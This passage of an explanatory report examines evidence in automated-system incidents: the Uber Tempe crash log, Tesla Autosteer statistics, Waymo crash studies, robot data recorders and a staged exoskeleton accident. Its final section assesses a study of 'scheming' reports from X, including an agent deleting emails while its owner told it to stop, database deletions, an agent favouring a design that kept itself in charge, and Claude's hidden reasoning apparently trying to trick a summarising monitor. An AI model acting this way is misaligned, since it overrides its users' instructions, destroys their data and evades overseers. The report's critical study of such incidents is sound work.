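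The evidence for the braking is weaker. The World Economic Forum's *Watch as this intelligent car predicts a collision before it even happens* (2017) reports that Noordsij told Electrek the car braked before the driver could react, but the car in the video belonged to Frank van Hoesel, not Noordsij. According to Boing Boing (2016), van Hoesel did not realise why his car was braking until he saw the crash. Even a video that clearly showed the Tesla slowing down could not show whether the software or van Hoesel had slowed it.

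Tesla's documentation shows that the company designed the car to do this, which makes the radar explanation plausible but does not prove that the radar detected the SUV from under the car in front. ScienceAlert points out that the car in between was a hatchback, smaller than the SUV, so the SUV was not completely hidden. The hatchback may also have braked just before the impact, and the Tesla may have reacted to that. The Tesla's log could show which object triggered the warning, when the software commanded the brakes and whether anyone was pressing the pedal. Neither Tesla nor van Hoesel appears to have published the log.

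### The Tempe crash, second by second

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how much an investigator can learn from such a log. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road. A test driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US federal agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame, used recordings from Uber to reconstruct the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Investigators checked the data on the car's movements against Volvo's own control modules.

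| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software took the pedestrian for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object (lidar, which measures distance with laser light) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or driving along the next lane |
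| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer round it; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alert sounds, software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Test driver turns the wheel |

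The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object as she walked steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

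The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or more abruptly than 5 m/s³. The software then delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, without alerting the driver. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After that second, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gently, even if hard braking could have made the collision less severe.

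Removing the delay alone would not have prevented the crash. Braking that increases at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds were left. A rough calculation puts the impact speed at about 35 mph instead of 39.

The log also shows that, before the alert, the car slowed by about four miles an hour for a right turn at the next junction. The software had planned this slowdown 3.6 seconds before the impact. In a video, it could easily look like a late attempt to spare the woman.

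The test driver told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the route and let drivers flag unusual events, but other records contradicted her. The tablet's data showed no interaction at the time, and her phone account had been streaming a television show throughout the journey. The camera inside the car showed her looking down for about five of the last six seconds. Investigators who went to the site at the same time of night also found that visibility was considerably better than in the footage from the road-facing camera, which would have helped her case because the pedestrian appears in it only two seconds before the impact. A police officer at the wheel of the car could see a colleague in dark clothes standing with a bicycle at the crash site from 637 feet away.

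### Why Uber's car had so little protection

The NTSB named the test driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. But it also traced the crash to decisions that Uber had taken months earlier:

- Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan.
- In autumn 2017 it reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.
- It had cameras to check whether its drivers were watching the road, but rarely looked at the recordings. Those it did examine between April 2017 and February 2018 showed 18 drivers breaking the phone rule.
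- It switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking whenever its software was driving, without fully replacing them.

Uber and Volvo switched those functions off because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. After the crash, Uber's engineers solved both problems with Volvo's help. The NTSB also criticised the state of Arizona for too little oversight, and noted that the pedestrian had crossed outside a crosswalk and had taken drugs that can impair judgement.

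Investigators could not have learned most of this from the car's log. They could tell from it why the software waited a second before acting, but they had to ask Uber why it had wanted the delay. They learned about the staffing and the unwatched recordings from company records and interviews.

### Near misses have no recorded alternative

Volvo simulated what its emergency braking would have done in Tempe if Uber had left it on. In 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, the car avoided her, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the driver did nothing. The second assumption is reasonable, because the recordings show that the driver did almost nothing until it was too late.

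Whether a car saved its driver depends on what the driver would have done without its help. Van Hoesel might have looked over the hatchback, seen the SUV braking and stopped in time on his own. No camera can record what he would have done without the warning. A log would help to reconstruct how much time he had, but his reaction would still be a guess.

Collecting more such stories does not show whether the system protects people. In a hypothetical fleet, emergency braking intervenes 1,000 times a year. In 950 cases the driver would have braked in time anyway, in 30 the system prevents a crash, and in 20 it brakes needlessly and the car behind hits the braking car. The net benefit is modest, at 10 fewer crashes a year, yet 980 drivers can sincerely report that the system saved them, and some will have video. To measure the benefit, researchers have to compare how often cars crash with and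 without the system under similar conditions.

### The disputed 40% for Autosteer

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), tried to make such a comparison for Autosteer, the part of Tesla's Autopilot that steers. In January 2017 it announced that the crash rate of Tesla cars had fallen by almost 40% after Autosteer was installed, and Musk promptly quoted the finding in a tweet, as Fortune (2017) reported. According to Electrek, crashes in which an airbag deployed had fallen from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles.

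Randy Whitfield of the consultancy Quality Control Systems asked NHTSA for the data and, when it refused, sued and obtained it. In *NHTSA's Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla's Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019), his company concluded that the 40% was an artefact of missing mileage. Nobody knew how far many of the cars had driven before they got Autosteer, and NHTSA left out the unclassified miles.

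An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the cars had 13 crashes in 16 million miles before Autosteer, about 0.8 per million, and the same rate afterwards. If 6 million of the earlier miles are missing from the data but all 13 crashes are included, the earlier rate comes out as 1.3 per million, and Autosteer appears to have cut the crash rate by almost 40%.

Among cars with complete mileage data, the crash rate rose by 59% after Autosteer was installed, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims*. There were 5,714 of these cars, according to Inshorts' *Study disputes report on Tesla Autopilot cutting crashes by 40%*, out of a total that Autocar gives as 43,781. That is about 13% of the fleet and may not be typical, so the increase does not show that Autosteer is dangerous. Quality Control Systems itself qualified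 the finding with the words "if these data are to be believed".

Even with complete mileage data, NHTSA could not have isolated the effect of Autosteer, because it compared cars before and after installation rather than miles driven with Autosteer on and off. The Drive objected that NHTSA had apparently not allowed for collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, had found to reduce frontal collisions by 40%. That finding is much better evidence than the Dutch video that such systems protect people.

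### Driverless taxis and human drivers

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis and publishes their mileage. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, used these figures to compare crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks for the same areas. It covered eleven types of crash. Crashes at intersections with reported injuries were 96% less frequent than for human drivers, crashes involving pedestrians were 92% less frequent, and crashes involving cyclists were 82% less frequent. Crashes with a suspected serious injury were 85% less frequent.

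*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a newer IIHS study from outside the company, has been submitted to a journal. It examined crashes from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes by driverless cars during that period, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the description of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%.

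This is much stronger evidence than the Autosteer figure, but it has limits. Waymo supplied the mileage, and the judgements about police reports are partly subjective. The cars did not use freeways, and almost half of their crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes, which by itself reduces injuries. The difference also varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 3% more in Austin, where there was relatively little data.

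There is too little data on rarer events to draw firm conclusions. Teoh and colleagues found three crashes with cyclists, slightly more per mile than for human drivers, but the confidence interval runs from about 60% fewer to more than three times as many. Even a 60% reduction would be smaller than the 82% that Kusano and colleagues found, but the two studies selected crashes in different ways. The absence of fatal crashes is also weak evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers. Human drivers would average about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, so a fleet exactly as dangerous would have none about a third of the time.

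Waymo has since reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over 220 million miles to March 2026, according to EVwire. But a low average crash rate can hide weaknesses in particular situations. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that the company recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway trips in 2026 after some of them drove through construction zones at speed.

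### Which events US companies have to report

NHTSA has required crash reports for automated vehicles since 2021, under an instruction called the Standing General Order. It applies to companies that NHTSA has named, 106 of them in May 2026, and covers cars that drive themselves as well as "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while the driver stays attentive. The system must have been on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. The current version took effect in June 2025, and NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out what it requires:

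| Type of crash | Self-driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report for this alone |
| Other property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, the car was the only vehicle involved, or the car struck something | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

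Companies must report a crash even if all they have is an unchecked allegation. An entry in NHTSA's database, like one in the AI incident collections, therefore does not mean the incident has been verified.

Under the order, a crash requires a physical impact. If the Dutch near miss had happened in the United States, Tesla would not have had to report it, because its car touched nothing and did not contribute to the collision ahead. If the same car had braked so sharply with Autopilot on that the driver behind swerved into a cyclist, Tesla would have had to file a report within five days. The order therefore covers harmful braking, at least when the consequences are serious, but not braking that prevents a crash. In May 2026, NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses and successful interventions because they would increase the burden on companies.

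Companies also don't have to report how many cars they operate or how far those cars drive, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the database alone. IIHS could calculate them for Waymo only because Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage.

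## A staged exoskeleton accident and the data recorder for robots

The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash almost second by second because it had detailed recordings and long experience with transport accidents. People who investigate a robot in a home, shop or warehouse often have neither. To address both problems, researchers in Bristol and Oxford have designed a data recorder for robots and have staged accidents in which investigators can practise using it.

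### Three questions and no blame

Aviation has had national accident investigators since 1915. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2021) proposes that investigators of robot accidents ask the same questions as aviation investigators: what happened, why it happened, and what has to change to prevent a repeat. The explanation should include any weaknesses in the design or operation of the system.

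Aviation investigations are meant to learn from accidents, so investigators work separately from anyone who assigns blame or decides who must pay. Nobody may use the information collected in a major investigation to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. Airlines also keep their safety teams separate from line management. A mechanic who expects to lose their job for skipping a check has good reason to keep quiet, and investigators would then never learn why the check was so easy to skip.

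Blame also tends to fall on whoever was closest to the machine. Winfield and colleagues cite the researcher M. C. Elish, who calls such people "moral crumple zones" because they take the blame for failures they could only partly control. When a machine seems to have acted on purpose, people may blame the machine instead, which can end the inquiry just as early.

### Why four alarms failed in the same flat

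Many investigators use the "Swiss cheese" model, in which safety depends on layers of defence, such as alarms, training, management decisions and regulations. Every layer has weaknesses, like the holes in a slice of cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The investigators try to find out why each hole was there.

Winfield and colleagues apply the model to a fictional woman called Rose, who lives alone with a robot that should call for help if she falls. She climbs on a chair, slips, and lies on the kitchen floor until a neighbour finds her. A paramedic notices the robot moving around the flat "aimlessly". There were four ways for the robot to detect the fall, and all of them failed:

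- Rose's calls were too weak for the robot to hear from more than two metres away.
- The cleaner's disinfectant had almost certainly damaged the robot's own sensors.
- The robot kept losing its connection to the hub that relays data from sensors in the flat.
- Rose had forgotten to put on her alarm bracelet.

The hub was the most serious weakness because the bracelet and the robot both needed it to raise the alarm. The bracelet would have been useless even on Rose's wrist, and the robot could not have raised the alarm even if it had heard her or seen her fall. A shared weakness like this makes it much more likely that every alarm fails at once. For illustration, if four independent alarms each fail one time in ten, all four fail together one time in 10,000. If all four depend on a hub that is down 5% of the time, they fail together at least 5% of the time, which is at least 500 times as often.

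Rose would have slipped even without the robot, so it did not cause her fall. According to its log, the robot had played a spoken request for help several times because it could not connect to the hub, but Rose probably did not understand the problem. The investigators therefore recommend a backup connection over the mobile network, and fault alerts that go to a maintenance engineer instead of Rose.

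### What the ethical black box records

Rose's investigators have a log because her robot carries an ethical black box. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that every robot should have one to continuously record sensor data and relevant internal states. They called it ethical because they thought it would be irresponsible to use social robots, which interact with people, without one. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does.

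Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft standard, with fields for:

- sensor readings, including touch, acceleration, sound and still pictures from the cameras;
- the position that the software demanded of each motor, and the position the motor actually reached;
- commands from people and the robot's replies;
- battery level and Wi-Fi connection;
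- a code for each decision, with a reason if there is one.

Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021) gives "turn left 40 degrees, avoid obstacle right" as an example of a decision entry for a small wheeled robot. By default, the recorder stores motor positions and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and a camera picture every ten seconds. It stores commands whenever they arrive and overwrites the oldest records when its memory is full.

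These rates may suit a slow robot, but they are too low for most cases in which robots seemed to act on purpose. The shelf in Perm probably fell within two seconds, and a humanoid robot can kick someone between one record and the next. In Tempe, the software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

The draft standard also makes every field for operational data optional, except the times and some checks on the record itself, presumably because robots differ so much. A recorder could therefore meet the standard without storing any decisions or commands.

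The draft also does little against tampering. Each record ends with a checksum, a number calculated from the contents, which reveals accidental damage. But Winfield and colleagues plan to use a non-cryptographic function, so anyone who alters a record can calculate a new checksum. In a case like the one in Perm, where the company had an interest in the result, investigators would need something stronger, such as digital signatures made with a key the company does not control.

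Every record contains two times, one from the recorder's clock and one from the robot's. The draft does not synchronize the clocks, but an investigator can subtract one time from the other to see how far apart they are. In the draft's sample log, a "Run" command appears between records from 8:40:38 and 8:40:40 but is timed at 8:40:27.1, the same as an earlier "Halt" command. This is evidently a copying error, but in a real log an investigator would have to work out whether somebody had given the command 11 seconds earlier.

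### Telling a remote command from the robot's own decision

Suppose the warehouse robot that stopped under the falling crate had a faster recorder than the draft requires. This invented excerpt covers the last few seconds:

| Recorder clock | Robot clock | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:42:07.10 | 18:42:05.70 | Laser scanner | Person 2.9 m ahead |
| 18:42:07.20 | 18:42:05.80 | Decision | Slow down: person ahead |
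| 18:42:07.25 | 18:42:05.85 | Motors | Demanded 0.4 m/s, actual 1.2 m/s |
| 18:42:09.80 | 18:42:08.40 | Remote command | Stop, from console 3 |
| 18:42:09.85 | 18:42:08.45 | Decision | Stop: remote command |
| 18:42:09.90 | 18:42:08.50 | Motors | Demanded 0 m/s, actual 0.4 m/s |
| 18:42:10.20 | 18:42:08.80 | Motors | Demanded 0 m/s, actual 0 m/s |
| 18:42:10.60 | 18:42:09.20 | Accelerometer | Sharp jolt from above |

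The robot slowed down autonomously. Its scanner detected a person, and a tenth of a second later the software decided to slow down, with no command in between. But a person stopped the robot, since the decision to stop came just after a command from console 3. The robot's clock is 1.4 seconds behind the recorder's in every row. If that difference changed halfway through, the investigator would suspect that the robot had restarted or that someone had edited the log.

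The ceiling camera has its own clock. If the crate hits the robot at 18:41:58.20 in the video and the jolt is at 18:42:10.60 in the log, the camera is 12.4 seconds behind. Suppose the crate starts to slide at 18:41:55.90 in the video. That is 18:42:08.30 on the recorder's clock, 1.5 seconds before the command to stop. Someone at console 3 had time to see the crate and react, but the log does not show whether they did. They may have stopped the robot for an unrelated reason, so before mentioning the crate, the investigator should ask them why they pressed the button.

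The lack of a command in the log proves little unless the recorder covers every way of giving one. In Saratov, an employee may have pressed a button on the robot's back before it started kicking. If so, a log of only remote commands would make the kicks look autonomous.

### The staged accident in Bristol

The recorder is part of RoboTIPS, a five-year British research project that also stages accidents with real robots. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one that volunteers acted out at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in February 2024. It involved a Tribonix upper-body exoskeleton, a powered 6.2 kg frame that helps the wearer lift up to 6 kg. Sensors measure the electrical activity of the wearer's muscles, and the software uses this to decide when to move the elbows. The recorder was designed to store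 12 values once a second: four muscle readings, two decisions, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

In the scenario, two warehouse workers, Paul and Mike, argue and scuffle while Paul is wearing the exoskeleton. Mike falls and hurts his back. He says Paul used the exoskeleton's extra strength to push him on purpose, which Paul denies. Mike goes home. Paul's manager and colleagues urge him to take a break, but he goes back to lifting boxes without waiting for a replacement supervisor. A box falls on his face, and the new supervisor finds him unconscious. The paramedic cannot move Paul's injured arm because the exoskeleton is stiff.

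Student volunteers played Paul, Mike, the second supervisor, the manager and the paramedic, and one of the researchers played the manufacturer's expert. They made up their own lines. For safety reasons, the volunteer playing Paul knew the whole scenario. The others knew only their own roles, so that they would see the accident or its aftermath for the first time. The organisers disconnected the exoskeleton's power while Paul was not moving a box. An unplanned fault also prevented the recorder from storing any muscle readings that day.

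The two investigators had not watched any of this and knew only what type of robot was involved. They inspected the scene and the exoskeleton, interviewed all six people and then read the log. They soon realised that they were investigating two accidents.

| Question | Testimony | Log | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did Paul push Mike? | Mike said yes, Paul said no | No arm movement by the exoskeleton; muscle readings missing | Perhaps not (low confidence) |
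| Why did the box fall? | Paul said the exoskeleton stopped responding; the manager thought Paul was upset and may have made a wrong movement | All values dropped to zero | The exoskeleton lost power (high confidence) |
| Why was Paul alone? | He ignored advice and did not wait for a supervisor | No information | He broke the company's safety rules |

Confidence about the push is low partly because there are no muscle readings, and partly because the recorder measured only the elbows, once a second. If Paul shoved Mike and pulled his arm back within a third of a second, the recorder had only a one in three chance of taking a reading during the movement. He could also have pushed with his shoulder or a stiff arm. Muscle readings might have shown that he tensed his arms, but not that he meant to knock Mike over.

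In the second accident, the log supports Paul's account over the manager's theory. Winfield and colleagues call the zeros unambiguous evidence of a power loss, but later acknowledge that a fault in the recorder could produce the same zeros. The stiff arm is separate evidence that the power failed. To remove the ambiguity, they recommend a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working. The recorder would need its own power supply to keep running after the robot stopped.

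The investigators made four recommendations to prevent similar accidents:

- Co-workers should keep a safe distance from anyone wearing the exoskeleton.
- A manager's instruction to stop work or wait for a supervisor should be binding.
- The exoskeleton should not freeze under load when the power fails.
- An alarm should warn the wearer when the muscle sensors fail.

The investigators thought they should have read the log before the interviews, because they could have asked more precise questions. But they also saw a risk, since a log can be very persuasive even though it records only part of what happened. Investigators could avoid this by first letting witnesses give their accounts freely, then reading the log and interviewing them again. The investigators also found the raw data hard to understand. They would have liked a tool to plot or replay it, and an exoskeleton expert on the team.

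### What a role-played accident can test

A staged accident is a good test of equipment and procedures. The organisers knew they had cut the power, so they could check the investigators' conclusion, which is rarely possible after a real accident. They also found practical problems, such as the ambiguous zeros, before anyone got hurt.

The staged accident is a much weaker test of how well investigators judge testimony. The volunteer playing Paul knew in advance that the exoskeleton would fail, so it is not surprising that his account matched the log. The scenario leaves open whether Paul pushed Mike, so there was no correct answer to check the investigators' conclusion against. The witnesses gave their accounts on the same day and had no real injuries, jobs or legal claims to worry about. In *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (2021), Webb, Dumitru and colleagues held online interviews with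 people acting as witnesses to a similar accident. Such interviews can show what people notice and speculate about, but they have the same limitation.

The investigators were not fully independent either. Carl Macrae, who led the investigation, had co-written the framework the exercise was testing. In *What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2020), Winkle, Jirotka and colleagues had planned to keep project researchers off the investigation team in a similar exercise with a home robot.

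One exercise also cannot show how much difference the recorder makes. To measure that, the researchers could have several teams investigate the same accident, some with the log and some without it.

### Most robots that hurt workers moved unexpectedly

Real accidents show why witnesses' impressions of a robot's movement need checking. *Safety of interactive robotics* (Malm, Viitaniemi and colleagues, 2010) examined 25 severe accidents in Finland. According to Winfield and colleagues' summary, the accidents occurred between 1989 and 2006, three were fatal, and in most of them the robot moved in a way the worker did not expect. But a normal movement can surprise someone who has misjudged the situation. Only about 20% of the accidents happened during undisturbed automatic operation, and many happened while someone was dealing with a problem.

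A robot can seem to attack someone while following its program. For example, a robot stopped by a jammed part may resume its cycle as soon as a worker removes the part. To the worker, it may seem as if the robot was waiting for them to come close.

In most of the severe Finnish accidents, a robot crushed a person against a rigid object. Malm and colleagues point out that safety practice at the time typically didn't allow a robot that had detected a collision to move again without human supervision. The robot might therefore keep a person pinned, which could easily look like malice. They suggest that letting the robot back away could save lives, although this might require changing the safety rules.

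American data show a similar pattern. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the victim, and at least 24 happened during maintenance. In one case, a laser-guided forklift restarted and crushed a worker who was removing debris from it. An older official count gave 61 deaths for the shorter period from 1992 to 2015. The counts may differ because they defined robot-related deaths differently. Layne excluded cases whose descriptions mentioned a robot that played no part in the death.

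The most recent large study covers less serious injuries. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims. The annual number fell by 51% over the period, and 87% of the claims involved robots fixed in one place. Not every claimant was hit by a robot. About a fifth of the claims were for overexertion, such as straining a muscle while loading parts, and in 19% the robot was not powered.

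*Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. Over 95% of them were in manufacturing, so the figures are of little use for understanding robots in shops and homes.

The records also contain little information about causes. The Ohio claims describe each accident in one to three sentences. In 55% of cases, Suresh and colleagues could not tell whether the robot was in a cage, and in 33% they could not tell whether it was powered. Sanders and colleagues studied 77 severe US accidents from 2015 to 2022 in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, and also called for more detailed descriptions. Even counting accidents is difficult. In OSHA's *Accident Search Results*, a list from the US workplace safety regulator, the keyword "robot" brings up the case of a worker crushed by a robot arm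 in February 2024, but also that of a worker who died of natural causes.

### Objections to a recorder in every robot

The cost of storing the data is probably not a serious obstacle. A robot with 20 motors that saves each motor's demanded and actual position 100 times a second, at four bytes per value, produces about 1.4 gigabytes a day. Ten pictures a second, at the roughly 300 kilobytes each in the draft's sample log, take up about 11 gigabytes an hour, but the recorder can overwrite them after a few hours. A housing that survives accidents and staff who can interpret the data may well cost more than the memory.

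Privacy is a bigger problem, particularly in homes, where a recorder could store hours of pictures and conversations. Short storage times help. Aircraft recorders keep 17 to 25 hours of data, and some car recorders keep as little as 30 seconds. A home robot could keep its motor data for days but save pictures and sound only after a fall or a jolt. But a robot that seems to protect a child without touching anyone might not trigger the recorder to save, and the pictures would be gone by the time anyone asked for them. A button that saves the last few minutes would let people nearby preserve the evidence.

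Manufacturers may also worry about revealing trade secrets. They could give the data to independent investigators in confidence, and a standard format would make the data easier to read. But the draft lets each manufacturer choose its own decision codes, so investigators would still need the manufacturer to explain them.

A recorder is least helpful with learned controllers. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) claims that a record of internal states would let an investigator find out "exactly why" a robot made a wrong decision. This is plausible if the robot reasons in explicit steps. But a trained neural network calculates its output from a huge number of values, none of which is labelled as the reason. If the manufacturer adds a "reason" field, the text in it may come from another program that had no part in the decision.

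The recorder can still preserve what investigators need for a controlled re-run, such as the software version, settings and sensor data. They could feed the warehouse robot's camera pictures into the same network, check that the robot would stop again, and then edit out the crate to see whether the robot would still stop. They would need more than one picture every ten seconds, and the manufacturer would have to give them access to the network.

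The 2022 draft is a request for comments and does not oblige anyone to install a recorder, but Winfield and colleagues hoped it would encourage regulators to require one. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* had already called for a mandatory standard recorder in driverless cars. When Winfield and colleagues wrote about Rose, Britain had no agency to investigate accidents with social robots, as it has for aircraft accidents, so her family would have had to rely on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out why the robot did not call for help.

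## Strange AI behaviour reported by users on social media

People who use chatbots or AI agents usually have a transcript of the messages and actions they exchanged with the system, a kind of record that owners of household robots often lack. Many users post a screenshot of the transcript when the system does something strange. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank in London, collected such posts from X (formerly Twitter) between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reports 698 distinct incidents and a 4.9-fold rise in the monthly number.

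The researchers looked for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what the developer or user intends. They also counted "scheming-related" behaviour, in which an AI system hides something or acts against people's intentions, but not necessarily both. The total of 698 therefore includes behaviour that does not meet their definition of scheming, such as an agent openly ignoring an instruction.

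### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The search picked out posts that mentioned AI, included an image or a link to a shared chat, and contained either a word for bad behaviour, such as "lie" or "delete", or an expression of alarm, such as "scary". A cheap language model then discarded the clearly irrelevant posts, having been told to keep any doubtful ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the rest, including the images, and scored each post from 0 to 9. The researchers kept posts that scored at least 5 and merged those about the same event.

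| Stage | Number left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts found by the search | 3,391,950 | – |
| Posts that passed screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Credible reports (score of 5 or more) | 895 | 0.49% |
| Distinct incidents | 698 | 78% |

About one incident remains for every 4,860 posts. This ratio does not measure how rare the behaviour is, because the search terms were very broad (including "problem" and "wtf") and most people who see an AI system misbehave never post about it.

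Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9.

A post gets a 5 if it contains clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour and mundane explanations, such as a misunderstood instruction, are less plausible than a scheming-related one. If a mundane explanation is at least as plausible, the post gets a 3 or less. This is a sensible rule for deciding what to look at next, but a post can get a 5 even when a mundane explanation is quite plausible. For illustration, if a mundane explanation had a 40% chance of being right in each of the 516 cases, about 206 would be mundane.

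A post can also score 5 because its evidence is partial, because its source is doubtful, or because the behaviour it reports is well documented but minor. The published scores therefore do not show how many of the 516 are poorly supported.

### Forged screenshots and AI confessions

Shaffer Shane and colleagues list four ways a post can mislead: the transcript is forged, the user exaggerates, an ordinary error looks like scheming, or the event took place in an experiment. They guarded against all four mainly through their instructions to Opus 4.6, which scored the posts. It was told to reject jokes, memes and advertising, give a zero to posts without a transcript, choose the lower score when in doubt, and assume an ordinary error if it could not decide. The researchers looked into the background of some incidents themselves but did not routinely contact the people who had posted them.

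Instructions like these can filter out clumsy fakes. But anyone can edit the words on a web page in their own browser and take a screenshot, and neither a person nor a language model can reliably detect the change from the picture. A link to a shared chat is much better evidence because the page is on the AI company's own site. The researchers say such links cannot be faked, but a link may leave out standing instructions that the user gave the chatbot elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that they could not verify one of the study's most striking examples, a screenshot in which Claude's hidden reasoning seems to try to trick a second model that summarises it.

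In several of the incidents, part of the evidence is the AI's own confession. One agent recommended a design that kept it in charge of other programs, and "admitted" to a "control bias" when the user confronted it. Such confessions are weak evidence of a motive, because a language model asked to explain its earlier behaviour writes a plausible explanation, and an accusing question makes an admission of guilt more likely. According to the study, a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, may not reflect what produced its behaviour either.

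One user reported that Claude published a website after a message approving this appeared in the conversation. Claude insisted that the user had written the message, but the user said Claude had generated it. A log that labels the source of each message would show who wrote it, just as a robot's log can show whether an action came from a remote command or the robot's own decision. Even if the log showed that Claude wrote the message, this would not prove that Claude meant to deceive anyone, because a model trained on conversations can also write the user's next message by mistake.

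### Counting each event once

Software grouped posts with similar wording, reducing the 895 reports to 809 groups. It then merged groups that involved the same product and the same type of action within 60 days, if their texts were at least slightly similar, leaving 690 groups. A review of every group with three or more posts corrected some wrong merges and brought the total to 698. The study calls this review manual but lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool.

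Merging reports of the same incident mattered most for viral stories. Of the 895 reports, 112 were about one OpenClaw agent that deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its owner told it to stop. OpenClaw is free software that lets a language model operate a person's computer and accounts.

The corrections were not always right. The review split five posts about the coding service Replit into five incidents. According to the study's own descriptions, however, one post is a later report of a database deletion, another is a follow-up about a wiped codebase, and a third is a round-up of several agents' mishaps. The five posts therefore describe perhaps two new events, and the database deletion appears to be one that *Fortune* covered in July 2025, before the study period began. A handful of such errors hardly changes the total of 698, but it shows that some posts appear later than the events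 they describe.

### Testing the scorer on 52 posts

To check the scoring, two experts independently scored 52 posts, then agreed on a consensus score for each. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between their consensus and Opus 4.6, the best of nine models.

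This doesn't mean the model judges better than a person. A consensus is usually less erratic than either opinion behind it, so it is easier to agree with. The two experts and the model also saw the same posts, so a good forgery could have fooled all three.

The small sample is a bigger problem. Only one in 205 screened posts scored 5 or more, so if the scorer wrongly passed just 0.2% of the posts it should have rejected, about 365 of the 895 reports (41%) would be false. Even if all 52 test posts had been irrelevant and the scorer had rejected every one, the test could have ruled out only error rates above about 6%. Having people investigate a random sample of the 698 incidents, including asking for the original logs, would be a better check.

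### Why the monthly number rose

The researchers compared the rise in incidents with two measures of how much people were posting:

| On X | 12 Oct to 12 Nov 2025 | 9 Feb to 12 Mar 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts about AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

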